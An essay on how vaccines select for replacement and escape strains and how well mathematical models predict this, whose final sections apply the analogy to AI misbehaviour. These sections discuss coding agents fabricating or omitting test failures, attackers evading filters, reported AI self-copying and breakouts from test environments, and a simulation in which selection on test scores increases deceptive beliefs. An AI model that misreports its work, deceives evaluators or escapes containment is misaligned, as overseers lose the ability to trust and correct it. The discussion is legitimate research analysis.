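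Pertactin loss can therefore explain almost none of the French resurgence, provided the samples were representative. They may not have been, because half came from babies under about four months old, whereas half of the people who tested positive in outpatient laboratories were adults. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that people lost immunity during the pandemic, when few were exposed to the bacterium. The causes of the earlier rebounds are harder to separate, because protection from acellular vaccines fades, diagnosis has improved, and vaccination has declined in some places. In Argentina, cases rose from 2002 although strains without pertactin were rare. No one has a reliable figure for the share due to escape, but the increases in France and Argentina show that whooping cough can return without it.

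It is unclear why the pertactin-producing strains came back. Some countries had adopted vaccines without pertactin, which removes the advantage of losing it. *Significant Decrease in Pertactin-Deficient Bordetella pertussis Isolates, Japan* describes a decline in strains lacking pertactin after such a change in 2012. In Belgium, however, these strains kept increasing for several years after most infants began receiving a vaccine without pertactin in 2014 or 2015. Martini and colleagues suggest that the post-pandemic drop in immunity also reduced the advantage of losing pertactin.

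### Pneumococci that switched capsules

Bentley and Lo (2021), in *Global genomic pathogen surveillance to inform vaccine strategies*, describe a globally common pneumococcal lineage that began with serotype 23F, which PCV7 covers, and changed capsule ten times. One change, several years before the vaccine arrived, produced a 19A strain that later spread in the United States. Vaccination therefore favoured a variant that already existed.

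Temime, Boelle and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of Capsular Switch on Invasive Pneumococcal Disease Incidence*, tried to estimate how much disease such switching could add. From four studies that followed 516 children in all, they calculated that a persistently carried strain had about a 0.15% chance of switching in any week (confidence interval 0.005% to 0.48%). The data were too sparse to show whether vaccination raised that rate, so they ran a transmission model with additional switching rates in vaccinated people ranging from zero to 1% a week.

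The model predicted that, without additional switching, invasive disease in children under two would fall by 48% within five years of PCV7's introduction. With switching at up to 1% a week, the predicted fall was still more than 40%. Switched strains caused at most three extra cases a year per million children, compared with a total of 187 before vaccination. But they could make up more than 30% of the strains capable of causing invasive disease, presumably because they partly displaced other strains that the vaccine did not cover.

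These predictions come from a simplified model and have little bearing on a single successful lineage such as the American 19A strain. They do match surveillance data showing that total disease in children fell. Escape accounts for part of the rise in serotypes the vaccine does not cover, and Bentley and Lo report that its contribution relative to ordinary replacement varies by country.

### Vaccines that met little replacement or escape

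Vaccination against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, or Hib, led to little replacement, even though Hib lives in the nose and throat, as pneumococcus does, and its conjugate vaccine targets only one of six capsule types. Hib was a leading cause of meningitis in young children until vaccination nearly eliminated it in countries with high coverage. Other capsule types and strains without a capsule still cause invasive disease, and type a has increased in some Indigenous communities in North America, but they cause far less disease in young children than Hib once did. This is probably because few children carried Hib even before vaccination, so removing it gave other strains few new hosts, and because the strains that children usually carry seldom cause invasive disease.

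Hib itself shows signs of genetic change. Kennedy and Read cite a Dutch study that found greater diversity among Hib strains after vaccination, but add that the public health consequences of such changes have often been unclear.

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a sexually transmitted virus with many types, about a dozen of which can cause cervical cancer. The first vaccines covered only two of these, types 16 and 18, which cause most cases. Infections with both types fell steeply among young women where coverage was high, and cross-protection also reduced infections with some related types, such as 31. Studies have found small increases in some uncovered types, but these vary between studies and are far too small to cancel the gain. Some of the increases may be unmasking, where types that were already present become easier to detect. HPV types often infect the same person together, which suggests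 they compete only weakly. Cervical cancer takes many years to develop, so for now the evidence on infections is stronger than the evidence on cancers.

Measles offers even less scope for replacement because it has only one serotype. No strain has escaped the vaccine, although measles mutates about as fast as similar viruses and decades of mass vaccination have put it under heavy selection pressure. Quanta Magazine lists it among the pathogens that do not seem to be evolving in response to their vaccines. Outbreaks continue mainly where many people are unvaccinated. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which never produced a strain that could spread among vaccinated people.

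### Why escape is rarer than drug resistance

Bacteria and viruses usually evolve resistance to a new drug within years. Most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals were resistant to penicillin six years after its introduction. Vaccines have a better record, which Kennedy and Read attribute to two differences between how vaccines and drugs work.

Vaccines usually act earlier in an infection than drugs do. A patient usually takes a drug after falling ill, when the pathogen population is already large and varied. Some of the pathogens may by chance resist the drug, and the patient may already be infectious. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks the pathogen while it is still scarce. In monkeys, measles vaccination reduced the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. Fewer copies mean fewer mutations, and any mutant that arises is less likely to reach another host. Drugs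 taken early can have the same advantage. HIV readily evolves resistance to zidovudine in infected patients, yet the drug cut infections fivefold among health workers who took it just after exposure.

Vaccines also tend to make the immune system attack many parts of the pathogen at once. If one copy in 100 million has a mutation that defeats one antibody, and an equally rare, independent mutation defeats another, only one copy in 10 million billion has both. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person may have about 100 different antibodies against the toxin. The mix of antibodies also varies between people, so a mutation that helps the pathogen in one host may be useless in the next. Measles and polio viruses readily escape single antibodies in the laboratory, which suggests that they remain stable in vaccinated populations partly because the immune system attacks many targets at once.

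The known failures fit this account. Marek's vaccines do not stop the virus from multiplying and spreading. Acellular pertussis vaccines have few targets and may not prevent transmission. The hepatitis B vaccine relies almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, and a single mutation can evade it. In Taiwan, the share of infected children who carried such mutants rose from 7.8% in 1984 to 23.1% in 1999. Hepatitis B has nonetheless continued to decline worldwide.

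The account has weaknesses. It explains cases that were already known, and Kennedy and Read acknowledge that developers may have succeeded mainly against pathogens with little capacity to change. It also does not help predict replacement, since a vaccine that acts early and hits many targets on one serotype would still allow other serotypes to spread.

### Conditions that favour replacement or escape

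These cases suggest five conditions to look for.

- The vaccine covers only some of the varieties that cause disease. Pneumococcal vaccines leave out most serotypes, whereas the polio vaccine covers all the known ones.
- The covered and uncovered varieties compete for the same niche. Pneumococcal serotypes do so strongly, and HPV types apparently do not.
- Suitable variation already exists or can easily arise. The American 19A strain predated the vaccine that favoured it, and many different mutations can disable pertactin.
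- Protection depends on a single narrow target, such as the hepatitis B site, so that one genetic change can defeat it.
- The pathogen continues to multiply and spread among vaccinated hosts, as the Marek's virus does.

Partial coverage and competition matter mainly for replacement, while a narrow target and continued transmission matter mainly for escape. Replacement and escape both need variation. Continued transmission can also favour virulence without escape, as in the chicken experiments.

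Researchers drew these conditions from a small number of cases whose outcomes they already knew. Hib met several of the conditions and still produced little replacement disease. The conditions are also a better guide to whether the mix of strains will change than to how much harm the change will do. In Belgium, for example, strains without pertactin became the majority, then vanished from the samples just as whooping cough returned.

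## Mathematical models of replacement and how well they predict

Epidemiologists use mathematical models to estimate how many cases a vaccine will prevent once other serotypes have spread. The simplest models group serotypes by whether the vaccine covers them and predict total disease. More complex models track individual strains and try to predict which will become common.

### The replacement formula

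Nurhonen and Auranen (2014), in *Optimal Serotype Compositions for Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination under Serotype Replacement*, derived a two-group model that needs only data from before vaccination. Let C be the number of new episodes of carriage per year and R the case-to-carrier ratio, with subscript v for serotypes in the vaccine and n for all others. Yearly disease before vaccination is then

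D = CᵥRᵥ + CₙRₙ

Suppose vaccination removes a share q of vaccine-type carriage, and other serotypes take the place of a share p of what it removed. Vaccine-type carriage falls to (1 − q)Cᵥ, while other carriage rises to Cₙ + pqCᵥ. If the case-to-carrier ratios stay the same, yearly disease becomes

D* = (1 − q)CᵥRᵥ + (Cₙ + pqCᵥ)Rₙ

Subtracting this from D gives the reduction in disease:

D − D* = qCᵥ(Rᵥ − pRₙ)

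Disease therefore falls only if Rᵥ is greater than pRₙ. The suppressed share q affects how much disease changes, but not whether it rises or falls. If the vaccine serotypes are more dangerous per episode than the others, disease falls even when replacement is complete. If they are less dangerous, the outcome depends on p, and when disease does rise, it rises further with a vaccine that clears more of its targets. The algebra is not specific to bacteria, so it can also describe AI misbehaviours if severity replaces R.

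For an example in which disease falls, suppose the children of a region have 100,000 episodes of vaccine-type carriage a year, and one in 1,000 leads to invasive disease. They also have 100,000 episodes of carriage of other serotypes, and one in 5,000 leads to invasive disease. That makes 100 + 20 = 120 cases a year. A vaccine clears 90% of vaccine-type carriage, and other serotypes replace everything it clears. Clearing 90,000 episodes prevents 90 cases, and the 90,000 new episodes cause 18, so total disease falls by 72 cases, to 48.

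Now suppose that only one vaccine-type episode in 5,000 leads to disease, compared with one in 2,000 for other serotypes. The region starts with 20 + 50 = 70 cases. The same vaccine prevents 18 cases, but replacement adds 45, so the total rises by 27, to 97. A vaccine that cleared 45% of its targets would cause half that increase. Disease would fall only if other serotypes replaced less than 40% of the cleared carriage, because Rᵥ is 40% of Rₙ.

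The formula becomes simpler when vaccination clears all vaccine-type carriage and other serotypes replace it completely, so that q and p both equal 1. Non-vaccine carriage then grows to fill the whole of the original total, and disease from it grows by the same factor. The fraction of disease that remains is

D*/D = (non-vaccine share of disease) / (non-vaccine share of carriage)

with both shares measured before vaccination. If the uncovered serotypes caused 20% of disease and made up 40% of carriage, half the disease would remain.

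### The two assumptions

The model assumes that the uncovered serotypes keep the same proportions relative to one another as they expand, and that each serotype's case-to-carrier ratio stays the same. These two assumptions together keep Rₙ constant.

Changes in the proportions of non-vaccine serotypes can reverse the prediction. In the first example, the average ratio of one in 5,000 could come from two serotypes, a mild one that makes up 90% of non-vaccine carriage and has a ratio of one in 10,000, and an invasive one that makes up 10% and has a ratio of 11 in 10,000. If the mild serotype filled every vacated place, replacement would cause 9 cases instead of 18. If the invasive serotype did, replacement would cause 99 cases, and total disease would rise from 120 cases to 129 instead of falling to 48.

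A strain's case-to-carrier ratio could rise if it acquired genes that made it more virulent, or if people became more susceptible. The non-vaccine carriage that existed before vaccination would then cause more disease too. In the first example, doubling the non-vaccine ratio would leave 86 cases instead of 48, and 20 of the 86 would occur because the old carriage had become more dangerous.

Both assumptions have some support. Nurhonen and Auranen compared the serotypes not covered by PCV7 before and after its introduction at three locations and found that their relative proportions had mostly stayed the same. The clear exception was 6A, which declined because of cross-protection. Assad and colleagues multiplied modelled carriage of each serotype in France in 2022 and 2023 by fixed, previously published estimates of its invasiveness. The results correlated strongly with observed disease (r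 = 0.82).

Individual serotypes follow the first assumption less closely. Phillips, Warren and colleagues (*Evaluating post-vaccine expansion patterns of pneumococcal serotypes*, 2020) analysed 10,396 swabs from children under five at an emergency department in southern Israel. If all uncovered serotypes had grown in proportion, each would have become 1.48 times as common among Jewish children and 2.03 times as common among Bedouin children. The median serotype became only about 1.35 times as common in both groups, while a few grew far more. Serotype 17F became an estimated 4.3 times as common among Jewish children (interval 1.8 to 13). Phillips and colleagues accept that models that treat uncovered serotypes as one group can still capture a vaccine's overall benefit, because the errors for individual serotypes partly cancel.

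*Pneumococcal carriage in children and their household contacts* reports that in England the mix of uncovered serotypes kept changing after 2012–13 and the group became more invasive overall, so the changes seem not to have cancelled out. A model that used the group's pre-vaccination ratio of disease to carriage would have predicted too little disease.

### Predictions for Finland

Nurhonen and Auranen applied the model to Finland, using average yearly cases from 2000 to 2009 and assuming complete suppression and complete replacement. They predicted the following numbers of invasive cases per year once the mix of serotypes had settled:

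| Age | No vaccine | PCV10 | PCV13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 99 | 59 (40% fewer) | 25 (75% fewer) |
| 5 and over | 658 | about 530 (20% fewer) | about 420 (36% fewer) |

The predictions for older people are much less certain, because few studies have measured which serotypes they carry. For this group the researchers used data from England and Wales, where PCV10 serotypes made up 53% of carriage. When they used the 62% figure from Finnish children instead, the predicted benefit of PCV10 in older people disappeared. In their uncertainty analysis, they also found a small probability that PCV10 or PCV13 would increase disease among adults, and an appreciable probability that PCV7 would.

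Researchers can also use the model to choose which serotypes a vaccine should contain. Under complete replacement, adding a serotype reduces disease only if its case-to-carrier ratio is higher than the average for the serotypes still outside the vaccine. The size of the reduction also depends on how widely people carry the serotype, so the best one to add may not be the one that causes the most disease or the one with the highest ratio. If people rarely carry a serotype, removing it leaves almost no room for others, and total disease falls by about the amount that serotype caused.

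By this test, a vaccine against serotype 11 or 35 alone would increase invasive disease in both young children and older people. People often carry these serotypes, which seldom cause invasive disease and keep out more dangerous ones. Serotypes 4, 7, 9V and 14 were worth targeting at any age. Targeting 6B reduced predicted disease in young children but increased it in older people, while serotype 3 was worth including mainly for older people.

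A vaccine designed for children may therefore be a poor choice for the population as a whole. Nurhonen and Auranen found that PCV13 was close to the best possible vaccine for under-fives. They also identified a hypothetical 14-serotype vaccine that would match it in children and reduce disease by 40% in everyone else. These rankings can mislead because they assume that a vaccine suppresses every serotype it contains equally well, and PCV13 contains serotype 3 but failed to suppress it.

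Finland introduced PCV10 in September 2010. *Pneumococcal serotype evolution in Western Europe* reports that invasive disease among infants under one fell 78%, from 50.7 cases per 100,000 in 2010 to 11.2 in 2014. Among people over 64, it stayed at 30 to 33 per 100,000 because other serotypes offset the fall in those the vaccine covered. The model had correctly predicted that young children would benefit much more than older people, but the fall in infants was almost twice the 40% predicted for under-fives, and older people did not benefit.

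The comparison is rough because the age groups differ and replacement was probably still under way in 2014. The prediction also depends on the share of disease caused by PCV10 serotypes. The predicted fall of 40% implies that they caused about 77% of disease in under-fives, but in 2010 they caused 84%. With that figure, the same formula predicts a fall of 58%.

### A test at nine sites

A better test compares predictions with outcomes in several places. Flasche, Le Polain de Waroux and colleagues (2015), in *The Serotype Distribution among Healthy Carriers before Vaccination Is Essential for Predicting the Impact*, tested an equivalent formula against the changes that Feikin and colleagues had measured in under-fives three years after PCV7. They found pre-vaccination carriage data for nine sites. The last two columns give disease after vaccination as a fraction of the level expected without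 it:

| Site | PCV7 share of carriage | PCV7 share of disease | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, national surveillance | 62% | 88% | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Alaska | 54% | 81% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Denmark | 33% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Northern California | 60% | 81% | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Australia, Indigenous | 30% | 66% | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Netherlands | 52% | 74% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Australia, non-Indigenous | 81% | 89% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
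| England and Wales | 61% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Navajo and White Mountain Apache | 38% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The predictions were generally close, and carriage data clearly improved them. For example, disease fell further in Denmark than in England and Wales, even though PCV7 serotypes caused a smaller share of disease in Denmark, because they also made up a much smaller share of carriage there and so there was less to replace. Predictions that ignored replacement overestimated the vaccine's benefit at every site. For the United States, they implied that 12% of the disease would remain, but 33% did.

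The test was not very demanding, however. Several of the confidence intervals were wide, and the carriage figure for Northern California came from only five children. The researchers also excluded Norway because disease from uncovered serotypes had apparently fallen there. The model predicted that 52% of Norwegian disease would remain, while Feikin and colleagues had estimated 17%. Their estimate assumed that a rising pre-vaccination trend would have continued, and without that assumption it becomes 46%, close to the prediction. This defence is plausible, but excluding a site because of its outcome makes a model look better than it is.

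The formula also helps explain an earlier forecasting failure. In *Dynamic models of pneumococcal carriage and the impact of the Heptavalent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (2010), Melegaro, Choi and colleagues used American data from before and after vaccination to simulate transmission between age groups in England and Wales. In *7-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination in England and Wales* (2011), Choi, Jit and colleagues report that previous modelling had assumed the vaccine would have a similar impact to that seen in America. Replacement was faster than assumed, and they re-estimated the model's parameters from English and Welsh data.

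PCV7 serotypes made up nearly the same share of children's carriage in both places, but the uncovered serotypes already caused 22% of disease in England and Wales, compared with 12% in the United States. From these figures, the formula predicts that almost twice as large a fraction of disease would remain in England and Wales. Modellers could therefore have seen from pre-vaccination data that they should not rely on the American experience. They could not have used the formula to predict how fast replacement would happen, because it applies only after carriage has settled.

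### Predicting which strains will spread

To predict individual strains, researchers need a reason why some should expand more than others. One candidate is negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait is most beneficial when it is rare. Suppose a gene gives bacteria a particular surface protein. While the gene is rare, few people have antibodies against the protein, so bacteria with the gene spread easily. As the gene becomes common, more people acquire those antibodies and the advantage disappears. The gene's frequency therefore tends to return to an intermediate level. Viruses that attack bacteria can have the same effect by adapting to whichever variants are common.

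Pneumococci differ in thousands of accessory genes, which some strains have and others lack. When vaccination began in Massachusetts, nearly half of the pneumococci carried by children there belonged to PCV7 serotypes. Six years later, the mix of strains was very different, but of more than 3,000 accessory genes, only two had become significantly rarer and none significantly more common. The strains that took over apparently had the same genes as those they replaced. The French data also fit this pattern. Assad and colleagues attribute 82% of the change there to shifts between serotypes within lineages that persisted, which would keep most of a lineage's genes in circulation.

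Azarian, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-dependent selection can forecast evolution in Streptococcus pneumoniae*, turned this idea into a score for each strain, by which they mean a lineage of closely related bacteria that may include several serotypes. They took the frequency of each accessory gene before vaccination, e, and its frequency among the non-vaccine bacteria alone, f. A positive e − f means that removing the vaccine serotypes makes the gene rarer than it used to be. A strain's score, ω, adds up these differences over all genes, weighted by the fraction k of the strain's members that have each one:

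ω = k₁(e₁ − f₁) + k₂(e₂ − f₂) + …

The model predicts that a strain will spread if its score is above the population average. For example, suppose vaccination would reduce the frequency of one gene from 50% to 30% and raise that of another from 40% to 55%. A strain with only the first gene scores 0.20, and a strain with only the second scores −0.15. The first strain should therefore gain at the expense of the second.

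Azarian and colleagues tested the model on 937 samples collected between 1998 and 2012 from carriers in Native American communities of the southwestern United States. The stable-proportions assumption did poorly, with 13 of 35 strains differing significantly from its predictions. The score correctly predicted whether a strain would rise or fall for 28 of 31 strains. But four of the 31 had no non-vaccine members in the first sample, so the researchers took those strains' genes from the sample in which such members first appeared.

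The model was less successful at predicting how common each strain would become. For the 27 strains with usable pre-vaccination data, its typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the simpler stable-proportions model. An error of 2.4 points is large because the average strain among 27 accounts for less than 4% of the total. The model explained about 22% of the variation in how much strains changed, compared with 2% for the simpler model. When the researchers used only the 119 samples from 2010, before PCV13 could have had any effect, the variation explained fell to 8% and the typical error rose to 3.0 points. This removed most of the model's advantage over the simpler one, although the researchers describe their predictions as robust to the change.

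The method can also score strains that have not yet reached an area, if researchers have sequenced them elsewhere. Two strains, including one with serotype 19A, first appeared in the southwestern samples after vaccination. Using genetic data from Massachusetts, Azarian and colleagues gave these two the highest scores of all the potential newcomers. They suggest that vaccine designers could have used such a score to anticipate 19A before PCV7, though they would have needed a sequenced sample of the strain. The model predicts only carriage, so forecasting disease also requires a reliable estimate of each strain's invasiveness.

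### Data from Nepal, Massachusetts and Southampton

In *A reusable model of pangenome selection informs optimal surveillance strategies over vaccine introductions* (September 2026), Lorenz, Hellewell and colleagues present a model that other researchers can adapt to new places. It simulates a population of pneumococci month by month. Vaccination makes the covered serotypes less likely to pass to new hosts, new strains arrive from outside, and frequency-dependent selection acts on some accessory genes. They fitted the model separately to 1,881 samples from children in Kathmandu, 616 from Massachusetts and 672 from Southampton, England.

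At all three sites, the model fitted the changes in strains significantly better than a version without frequency-dependent selection. The fit was worse when this selection acted on every accessory gene. In Southampton, it was then slightly worse than with no such selection. A version that tracked only serotypes fitted poorly, which suggests that forecasting individual strains requires whole genomes.

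Only 14 genes appeared to be under selection at all three sites, fewer than the 23 expected by chance, and a second method of choosing genes also found no more overlap than expected by chance. A forecaster therefore cannot simply use the important genes from one country to predict replacement in another. The results may also mean that the methods do not reliably identify the genes under selection.

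The good fit does not show that the model can forecast, because Lorenz and colleagues used data from after vaccination to set it up. They chose the genes under selection by finding those whose frequencies had changed least between the first and last samples. They also started the model with a population that included every combination of strain and serotype seen later. They acknowledge that the model's predictive power on real data has not yet been tested.

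They also simulated 20 years of data to find out how best to use a limited sampling budget. When the budget covered only 15 to 38 samples a year, collecting more samples every two or three years worked better than collecting fewer every year. For example, 30 samples every two years gave more accurate estimates than 15 every year, probably because 15 were too few to detect changes. Sampling every four years risked missing important changes. With 375 or more samples a year, sampling frequency made little difference.

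The three real datasets averaged between 88 and 171 samples a year. In the simulations, about that many samples a year were enough to estimate the vaccine's effect, but not the strength of frequency-dependent selection or the proportion of genes it affected. Because the simulated data came from the model, the advice on sampling depends on the model being roughly right.

### What the models predicted in advance

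Few of these results are strictly forecasts, meaning predictions published before the outcome. The British projections based on American experience were, but replacement made them inaccurate. The Finnish predictions used only pre-vaccination data, but they appeared in 2014, more than three years after vaccination had begun. Flasche et al. and Azarian et al. also used mostly pre-vaccination data, but they chose their assumptions and exclusions when the outcomes were already known. For instance, assuming complete replacement was easier to justify in 2015 than in 2000.

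The simple formula still deserves some confidence for total disease in young children in high-income countries, because it reproduced large differences between sites without any parameters fitted to each site's results. It deserves less confidence for adults, because researchers have seldom measured carriage in them, and for low-income countries, because Flasche and colleagues had no outcomes there to test it on. The evidence for predicting individual strains is weaker still. Lees, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *Recent approaches in computational modelling for controlling pathogen threats*, list accurate strain forecasts, verified in multiple datasets, among the things vaccine designers still need.

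The models have been worst at predicting rare but dangerous strains. In Israel, Phillips and colleagues estimated that increased carriage in children explained 624 extra cases of invasive disease between 2009 and 2016 but left another 462 unexplained. Serotype 12F accounted for 156 of these. It may have spread in an epidemic unrelated to vaccination, or among adults who were not swabbed.

Serotype 24F was similarly hard to foresee. Nurhonen and Auranen had grouped all of serogroup 24 under "other" because it caused so little disease in Finland. In France, 24F later became a major cause of invasive disease. It spread within a lineage that had mostly carried serotypes 19A and 19F before vaccination and had declined after PCV13 removed 19A. *Analysing pneumococcal invasiveness using Bayesian models of pathogen progression rates* (2022) identifies both 12F and 24F as highly invasive. It also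 lists several other serotypes outside current vaccines that may be just as dangerous, but the samples are too small to be sure.

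## Whether AI misbehaviours face selection as pathogens do

Biologists often define natural selection by three conditions that Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, some survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the traits that made the difference. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that these conditions leave open who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as selection by drought. The conditions are also not enough to make one variant replace another that has been suppressed. Pneumococcal serotypes replace one another because they compete for a limited number of noses and throats. If two AI misbehaviours don't compete for anything, a developer can suppress one without making room for the other.

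### Four places where selection could act

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task vary, and changes to its weights preserve the tendencies behind the high-scoring ones. The limited resource is probability, because the probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to 100%. A model that gives one reply less often must therefore give others more often.

Some of those other replies may be honest. Suppose that on tasks with failing tests, a coding agent fabricates its results in 50% of reports, omits the failures in 10% and reports honestly in 40%. A penalty removes 90% of the fabrication, which frees 45 percentage points. If omission and honest reporting grow in proportion, they rise to 19% and 76%. Omission takes 9 of the 45 freed points, so the replaced share p is 20%. But if the grader gives higher scores to reports that mention no failures, omission could take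 all 45 points and reach 55%. If the grader also catches omissions, p could be zero.

Misbehaviours that arise on different prompts don't compete for probability. When an agent stops inventing test results, that frees no probability for dangerous chemistry instructions. Faults that can easily appear in the same reply don't compete either. A report can both flatter the user and omit failures, so removing the flattery need not add omissions. Training may still make such faults rise or fall together without any competition between them, because the same weights produce every reply.

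Developers also select among whole models when they choose which version to release. The candidates differ in their faults, and later models inherit the chosen one's weights, training data or methods. Candidates compete for the release and for the money to develop a successor. If a developer rejects every version that fabricates, and the remaining versions happen to omit more, omission becomes more common. A fault that the tests miss can also spread because it comes with abilities the developer wants.

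When a developer selects among candidate models, rejecting one misbehaviour need not make another more common. If fabrication and omission are uncorrelated across the candidates, rejecting those that fabricate leaves the rate of omission about the same. The developer can also reject every candidate and train another. Selection also has less effect on models than on bacteria because there are far fewer generations of models and, as Boudry and Friederich point out, companies borrow one another's innovations, which mixes the lines of descent.

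Users and attackers choose among models, prompts and ways around restrictions. They copy prompts that work, and they can copy and modify models whose weights are public. Their time and money are limited, so someone with one working method has little reason to look for a second until a filter blocks the first. However, a user who asked out of curiosity may give up when blocked, and an attacker with enough computing power may already be trying every method at once. In either case, blocking one method doesn't lead to more effort on the others. The share of people who switch methods rather than give up probably varies by type of misuse.

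The last place to look for such selection is text that leads people or models to reproduce it, as a chain letter does. The wording and themes vary, and people pass the text on by pasting it into new conversations or posting it online, where developers may collect it as training data. Such texts compete for attention because someone absorbed in a months-long conversation with one AI persona has less time for another. But if few people are affected, nearly all potential users are already available to other personas, so removing one persona opens up little room for the rest. The same was true of removing Hib, which few children carried.

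### The dispute over breeding and blind evolution

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warn that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

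Their argument that bears most directly on safety interventions is that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving system favours variants that get around it, as widespread antibiotic use favours resistant bacteria. Such a system need not be very intelligent. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

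The philosophers Boudry and Friederich had already answered a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They say that people control which AI systems are developed and released, so the process resembles breeding. Dogs underwent severe selection, yet it often made them meek, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They argue that competition between companies need not favour dangerous products either. Airlines competed for passengers who wanted safe flights, and flying became safer. Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could breed lethal AI systems, and that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They deny only that human-controlled selection will by default make AI selfish or power-seeking.

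Müller and colleagues reply that animal breeding is a poor comparison. Farmers selected for traits like milk yield and fur colour, which don't affect their ability to control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make AI harder to control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. That example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while AI agents now write code and use the internet.

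The two sides also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues say the breeding argument assumes central control, but anyone can cheaply copy and modify an open-weight model, and hobbyists, companies and competitors all influence which versions succeed. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of farmers produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages without a common plan. He adds that people with different aims will breed in different directions, so AI systems are less likely to converge on a single trait such as selfishness.

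Müller and colleagues also argue that later selection can undo a developer's work. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and attackers for offensive capability. Boudry accepts this but says the resulting harm comes from human intentions, as when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

That concession matters more than the disagreement for a forecast of net harm. If attackers choose models that evade a filter, the filter will prevent less misuse than expected from tests, whether or not anyone calls the process evolution. Boudry's distinction is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will evolve a drive to survive, but other misbehaviours may still replace a suppressed one.

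Deception is a harder case for the breeding argument, since a model might behave well only because it recognises that developers are selecting for good behaviour. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a model must already have selfish aims, so selection cannot explain those aims. A Darwinian explanation would require deception to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry adds that models produce deceptive text because they learned from people who deceive, and that developers retrain models when they see it.

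Developers can select against a misbehaviour only if they see it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that evaluators can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees in a rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says that breeders worked this way for millennia. The breeders' record is mixed, however. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. People controlled those potatoes' reproduction throughout and still got a harmful trait they had not selected for.

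Researchers also disagree about how close AI is to evolving without human control. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves and the more successful ones become parents. Boudry regards this as breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine success. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, one of them by breaking into other computers. A reader commenting on Boudry's rejoinder mentions an agent system built on OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Copying and breaking out amount to evolution only if inherited differences affect which copies spread, but these cases weaken Boudry's claim that AI has been under "total domestication" for its entire history.

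Both sides agree that if AI systems began reproducing in the wild, attempts to destroy them that missed some would favour those hardest to destroy. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, whereas Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans.

The containment argument may be too sweeping, because measles has not escaped its vaccine despite decades of selection pressure. However, AI systems may produce advantageous variants more readily than viruses do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that they could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of relying on random mutations. An attacker who learns why a filter blocked one prompt can likewise write a better one. The analogy with measles may therefore be too reassuring for AI, particularly for misuse by skilled people.

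In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but say regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. Forecasters have the same difficulty with open-weight models, because neither side says how much human control would have to disappear before breeding became blind evolution.

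### Eicher's simulation

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) explored what happens when test scores determine which models have successors. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal, which is how much it helps or hurts the model's test score, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief with a positive signal and a negative true value counts as deceptive.

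In each generation, the program gives every model a test whose questions activate some of its beliefs. The model's score is the average signal of those beliefs, weighted by how strongly each question activates them. The program then picks parents for the next generation at random, with better odds for higher-scoring models. In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies of their parents. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

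The most important setting is the correlation between signal and true value, written ρ. If ρ is 1, the test measures exactly what matters, and if ρ is 0, a belief's effect on the score is unrelated to the good it does. When both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% when ρ is 0, about 17% when it is 0.5, about 10% when it is 0.8 and zero when it is 1.

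After selection with ρ at 0, the deceptive share averaged 35%. Such a rise follows from the set-up, because selection tends to remove beliefs with negative signals, whether they do good or harm. If it removed all of them, half of the remaining beliefs would be deceptive, since the test provides no information about true value.

Final test scores barely changed with ρ, averaging between 0.39 and 0.43, while average true value rose from −0.03 when ρ was 0 to 0.40 when it was 1. A developer in this simulation could not tell from good scores whether the test measured the right thing. Selecting more strongly for high scores mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on how much deception remained.

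One version of Eicher's model has three clusters of beliefs. Benign and deceptive beliefs both have an average signal of 0.7, but their average true values are 0.7 and −0.7. Neutral beliefs average 0.2 for signal and 0.1 for true value. When deceptive beliefs started at 10% of the total, they ended at about 32%, and when they started at 50%, they ended at 55%.

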